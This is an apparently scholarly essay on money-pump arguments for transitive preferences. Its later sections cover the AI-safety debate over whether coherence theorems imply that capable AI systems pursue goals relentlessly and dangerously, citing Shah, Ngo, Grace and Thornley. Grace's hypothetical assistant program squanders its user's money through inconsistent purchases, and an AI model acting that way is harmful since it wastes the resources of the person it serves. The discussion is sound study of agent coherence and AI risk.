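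The last assumption means it doesn't matter how rare such dealers are. Gustafsson takes the possible loss to be a symptom of something wrong with the preferences. He doesn't claim that people with circular preferences tend to lose money, and he cites evidence that people don't let anyone pump them for money indefinitely. The argument covers only circles of strict preference. To defend transitivity in full, including for indifference, he also has to assume completeness.

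Separability is open to question, because a trader might avoid the loss by making a plan and keeping to it. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, describes a rule that such a trader could apply to a whole series of choices, which is never to end up with an option that another available option covers. One option covers another if the trader prefers it both to that option and to everything that option beats. The trader could end up with M, H, R, or M minus the fee. M covers M minus the fee, since the trader prefers M and both beat H and lose to R. None of the other three is covered, so the rule permits any of them and forbids only M minus the fee, the outcome in which the trader is exploited.

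To follow the rule, the trader must at some point turn down an exchange they would prefer to make. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's overall preference at the moment of choice. He adds that if the trader changes their preferences to avoid the loss, the money pump argument has succeeded. Thoma's best reply is that a trader with circular preferences can't always choose in line with them anyway. If the dealer offered M, H and R together, the trader would prefer one of the others to whichever they picked.

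This seems to show that circular preferences don't have to cost anything, as long as people can stick to a plan. But Thoma's rule and Gustafsson's argument both assume that M minus the fee is worse than M, and the trader might disagree.

### Whether the trip was worth 3

Suppose the trader from the first table says, "I enjoyed going round, and it was worth 3 to me." Gustafsson accepts that giving up money one doesn't care about isn't irrational. He also wants the description of an outcome to include everything the agent cares about. If the trader cares about having gone round, the M they started with and the M they ended with are different outcomes.

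Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the everyday example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They just wanted to go to Paris for a while, though the airline could claim to have money-pumped them.

If the trader values the booking at *m* and the round of exchanges at *t*, they end up with *m* + *t* − 3 instead of *m*. They lose if *t* is less than 3, break even if it is 3, and gain if it is more. The dealer's ledger records the bookings and the payments but not *t*. So the pump shows a loss only if we already know enough about what the trader cares about to say that they value the round at less than 3.

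We can test the trader's explanation by changing the offers. The dealer could offer R for 1 and announce that no more offers will follow. A trader with circular preferences would still buy it, while one who only wanted to complete the round would not. If the trader says they enjoy each exchange for its own sake, the dealer could charge 1 to swap R for M, which reverses the direction of the circle. Someone who likes swapping might pay for that, but someone who prefers Rome to mountaineering would refuse. The dealer could also double the prices. If the trader then decides that the full round was worth 6, they are probably making excuses.

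The pump is less clearly a loss for Maurice himself. Suppose he plans to spend a week at home, and a friend charges him 1 for each change of plan. He pays to go mountaineering instead, then to go to Rome, and then to stay at home after all, which leaves him with his original plan and 3 poorer. But when the friend first offered the mountains, staying at home for free would have been cowardly. If Maurice cares only about the option he turned down last, he has paid 3 to stay at home with a clear conscience, which could be worth the money. If he suspects that Rome was just an excuse for avoiding the mountains, he has paid 3 and is still a coward.

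Gustafsson's first assumption doesn't count against the Maurice with the clear conscience, because he could not have got the same outcome for free by refusing the offers. To money-pump Maurice, the friend would need to offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. This resembles the non-practical comparison that Dreier asked him to imagine, but Gustafsson thinks someone could actually offer it. On his view, Maurice may care about cowardice but not about the list of alternatives as such, so staying at home after refusing Rome is the same outcome as any other way of staying at home without cowardice. If Maurice had already proved his courage on the same mountain last year, he could refuse it without being a coward. If he still chose it over home, his preferences would be circular.

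This is a useful way to make a hidden preference testable, but it relies on the principle, stated by Gustafsson, that theorists should treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Broome argued that no moderate Humean can accept such requirements. Gustafsson also needs them elsewhere, to answer a trader who claims to prefer H to "M when I could have kept M for free". He replies that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, since the chance has already gone. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may prefer, which a purely formal decision theory would not do.

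The restriction is also questionable in itself. Many people would rather miss a concert than pay a tout for a ticket they could have had for free that morning. They may be proud or stubborn, but they aren't obviously irrational.

The pump is more persuasive where the agent's concerns are clear. The main example in Baumann's *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) is Fred, who is choosing lunch. He prefers spaghetti for $4 to pizza for $2, and saltimbocca for $6 to the spaghetti, because the food is better each time and an extra $2 hardly matters to him. But an extra $4 does matter, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. In Baumann's illustrative figures, spending an extra $2 lowers Fred's utility by 0.001 and spending an extra $4 lowers it by 0.799. Baumann thinks Fred is perfectly rational, but he considers Kurt irrational because Kurt has circular preferences among three fruits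 and cares only about their taste.

Suppose a waiter charges Fred 10 cents for each change of order. Fred might pay it every time, since it is less than the $2 he ignores. After 14 rounds he would have his pizza and be $4.20 poorer, and he minds a loss of that size. In this example he gets no pleasure from changing orders, so he has done badly by his own standards. But he could avoid the loss by deciding to stop after one round, without giving up any of his three preferences.

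### A utility function for any behaviour

The question of what preferences are about also arises in a debate about artificial agents. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimisation would remove any inconsistency that humans could spot in an AI system, because inconsistencies are wasteful. Many readers concluded that a highly intelligent system would maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals relentlessly and perhaps dangerously. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that maximising expected utility doesn't imply pursuing goals in this way.

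Shah's argument rests on a construction that others had noticed before. Take any agent, and let its policy be the rule that gives its action after each possible history. For a history h and an action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then maximises total utility by doing what it actually does, and the same construction works for a robot that only twitches. The trader accepts all three offers and scores 1 each time, for a total of 3. If it had refused any of them, it would have scored 0 for that choice and at most 2 in total. If departing from the policy could prolong the sequence, the agent might collect extra points later, so the function should then give 0 to everything after the first departure.

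The construction is correct, but we can't use it to predict what the trader will do, because we need to know the whole policy before we can write down the function. Suppose the dealer makes three offers, each of which the trader can accept or refuse. The trader might face the second offer after either of two histories, and the third after any of four. That makes seven decision points and 2⁷ = 128 policies, each of which maximises a utility function constructed from it. If we watch the trader accept the first two offers, 32 policies remain, of which 16 accept the third offer and 16 refuse it. Learning that the trader maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any of these 32.

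Labelling each option with its alternatives made every pattern of choice transitive in the same way. In their second absurd interpretation, Armstrong and Mindermann took the agent's reward to be much the same function.

Even *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply saying that Shah overlooks a connection between consistency and goals, calls the argument technically sound. Most other replies try to restrict what the utility function can be about.

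### Restricting what counts as an outcome

One way to do this is to let utility depend only on resources or on the state of the world at a given moment. If it depends only on the final booking and the cash, the trader who goes in a circle has lost 3, and Shah's function is ruled out.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return. If the traveller's preferences are about whole histories, they may just like round trips, and no behaviour could count as incoherent. If their preferences are about momentary states, they have wasted $150. But defining preferences over momentary states excludes some ordinary goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single state of the world contains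 enough information to show that they succeeded, since the records could be lost or false. Similarly, a musician may want to play a whole song, not just the last note while believing they have played the rest.

Ngo also points out that the traveller never returns to quite the same state. They are older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the trip. We can call the journey a circle only if we ignore such differences, and the theorems don't determine which ones to ignore. We normally ignore the differences people don't care about. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor basis for predicting behaviour, although he later added a note that he was rethinking his two definitions.

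Wei Dai suggested, as a compromise, treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimising process in our world is likely to distinguish them. Nobody is likely to care about the exact sequence of a robot's twitches, so this rule would exclude a function that rewards only that sequence. The rule seems sensible for predicting which agents will exist, but it would not exclude the traveller who likes round trips, because many people like them.

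Favouring simple descriptions doesn't rule out the traveller either. Shah's function needs a complete list of what the agent does, so a rule that favours short descriptions would often count against it. But "make as many exchanges as possible" is about as short as "have as much money as possible", and a trader who pays to go round for ever maximises the number of exchanges. A preference for simplicity can help us reject convoluted accounts, but we can't use it to decide which of two simple ones is true of the trader.

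Others appeal to how people train artificial agents. Training that rewards results will tend to weed out systems that waste resources by going in circles, including any that value doing so for its own sake. This may well be a good reason to expect future systems to care about results, but it comes from facts about training. The theorems would apply just as well to an agent that cared about something else.

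### Grace on what goes on inside the agent

Grace replies that an agent can be inconsistent even if an observer can make its behaviour look consistent, because coherence depends on how behaviour fits with the preferences and beliefs that produce it. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the program in fact wants the user to have more money and a better membership, and weighs these differently each time, it has wasted the user's money by its own standards, even though we could invent a preference for exactly these purchases.

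Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy where they are. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Only the second couple have a reason to change something, and they will probably drive off eventually. Similarly, an agent with conflicting preferences may have a reason to revise them, and so may its designers. More consistent rivals may also outcompete the agent.

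This pressure can change how likely different behaviours are without making any of them impossible. Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones. If it revises its preferences, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a passion for one particular sequence of trades. She thinks such revisions will usually make agents pursue their goals more effectively. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She is also unsure whether, by its own standards, an incoherent creature should always want to reform.

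Ngo replied that Grace doesn't say what these inner preferences are. Her closest attempt at a definition is a tendency to bring about certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which defines them by behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. The points are related to real health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising them would make little progress.

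The complaint is fair, since Grace needs some account of inner preferences to say when an agent is in conflict. But a definition that covers a range of circumstances is not as empty as Shah's construction. The program's behaviour when offered the evening deal before the upgrade, or when the user has no money, would be evidence about what it was trying to do. Shah accepts that the argument makes sense for an agent that already cares about things, but he objects to inferring from intelligence alone that an agent cares about things.

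### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds that no theorem shows that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility can end up with something worse than they could have had, though participants in the debate often cite theorems as showing this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey contain nothing about losses. The best-known results about sure losses from bets restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. Money pumps do concern losses from preferences, but they are arguments with debatable assumptions.

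Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this. The agent might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has turned down. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, this policy never requires it to choose against a preference.

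The policy is less help to someone with circular preferences. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, our trader could follow it only by keeping M at the last offer, even though they would rather have R. So Thornley's criticism does little to weaken the pump argument against circular preferences. It does weaken Gustafsson's case for full transitivity, which assumes completeness.

### Whether the pump supports transitivity by itself

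We can't use the money pump to find out whether an agent's preferences are circular. It assumes that the final booking is the same outcome as the first, and that the trader minds losing the money. For a trader who values the round trip at more than 3, one of these assumptions is false. If both are true and the trader would buy each exchange on its own, we already know that the preferences are circular and violate transitivity.

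The money pump can still add a reason to care about the violation. Baumann and Filipović doubt that every circle is a mistake, and repeating the rule would not persuade them. But the muddled Herb, who wants only a higher return, might pay a broker 1 for each exchange of Volkswagen for Renault, Renault for Fiat and Fiat for Volkswagen. He would end up with the same shares and less money, which is worse by the only standard he has. He couldn't say that he enjoyed the trading, and the loss should matter to him even if he has never heard of transitivity. He would need to do something about his preferences, though he could keep them and follow a plan like Thoma's.

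Moderate Humeans can use this argument without Gustafsson's requirements of indifference. They need only the facts that Herb wants the money and doesn't care whether he has been round the circle. But they have to accept that an investor who enjoyed the round trip could make the same payments without making a mistake.
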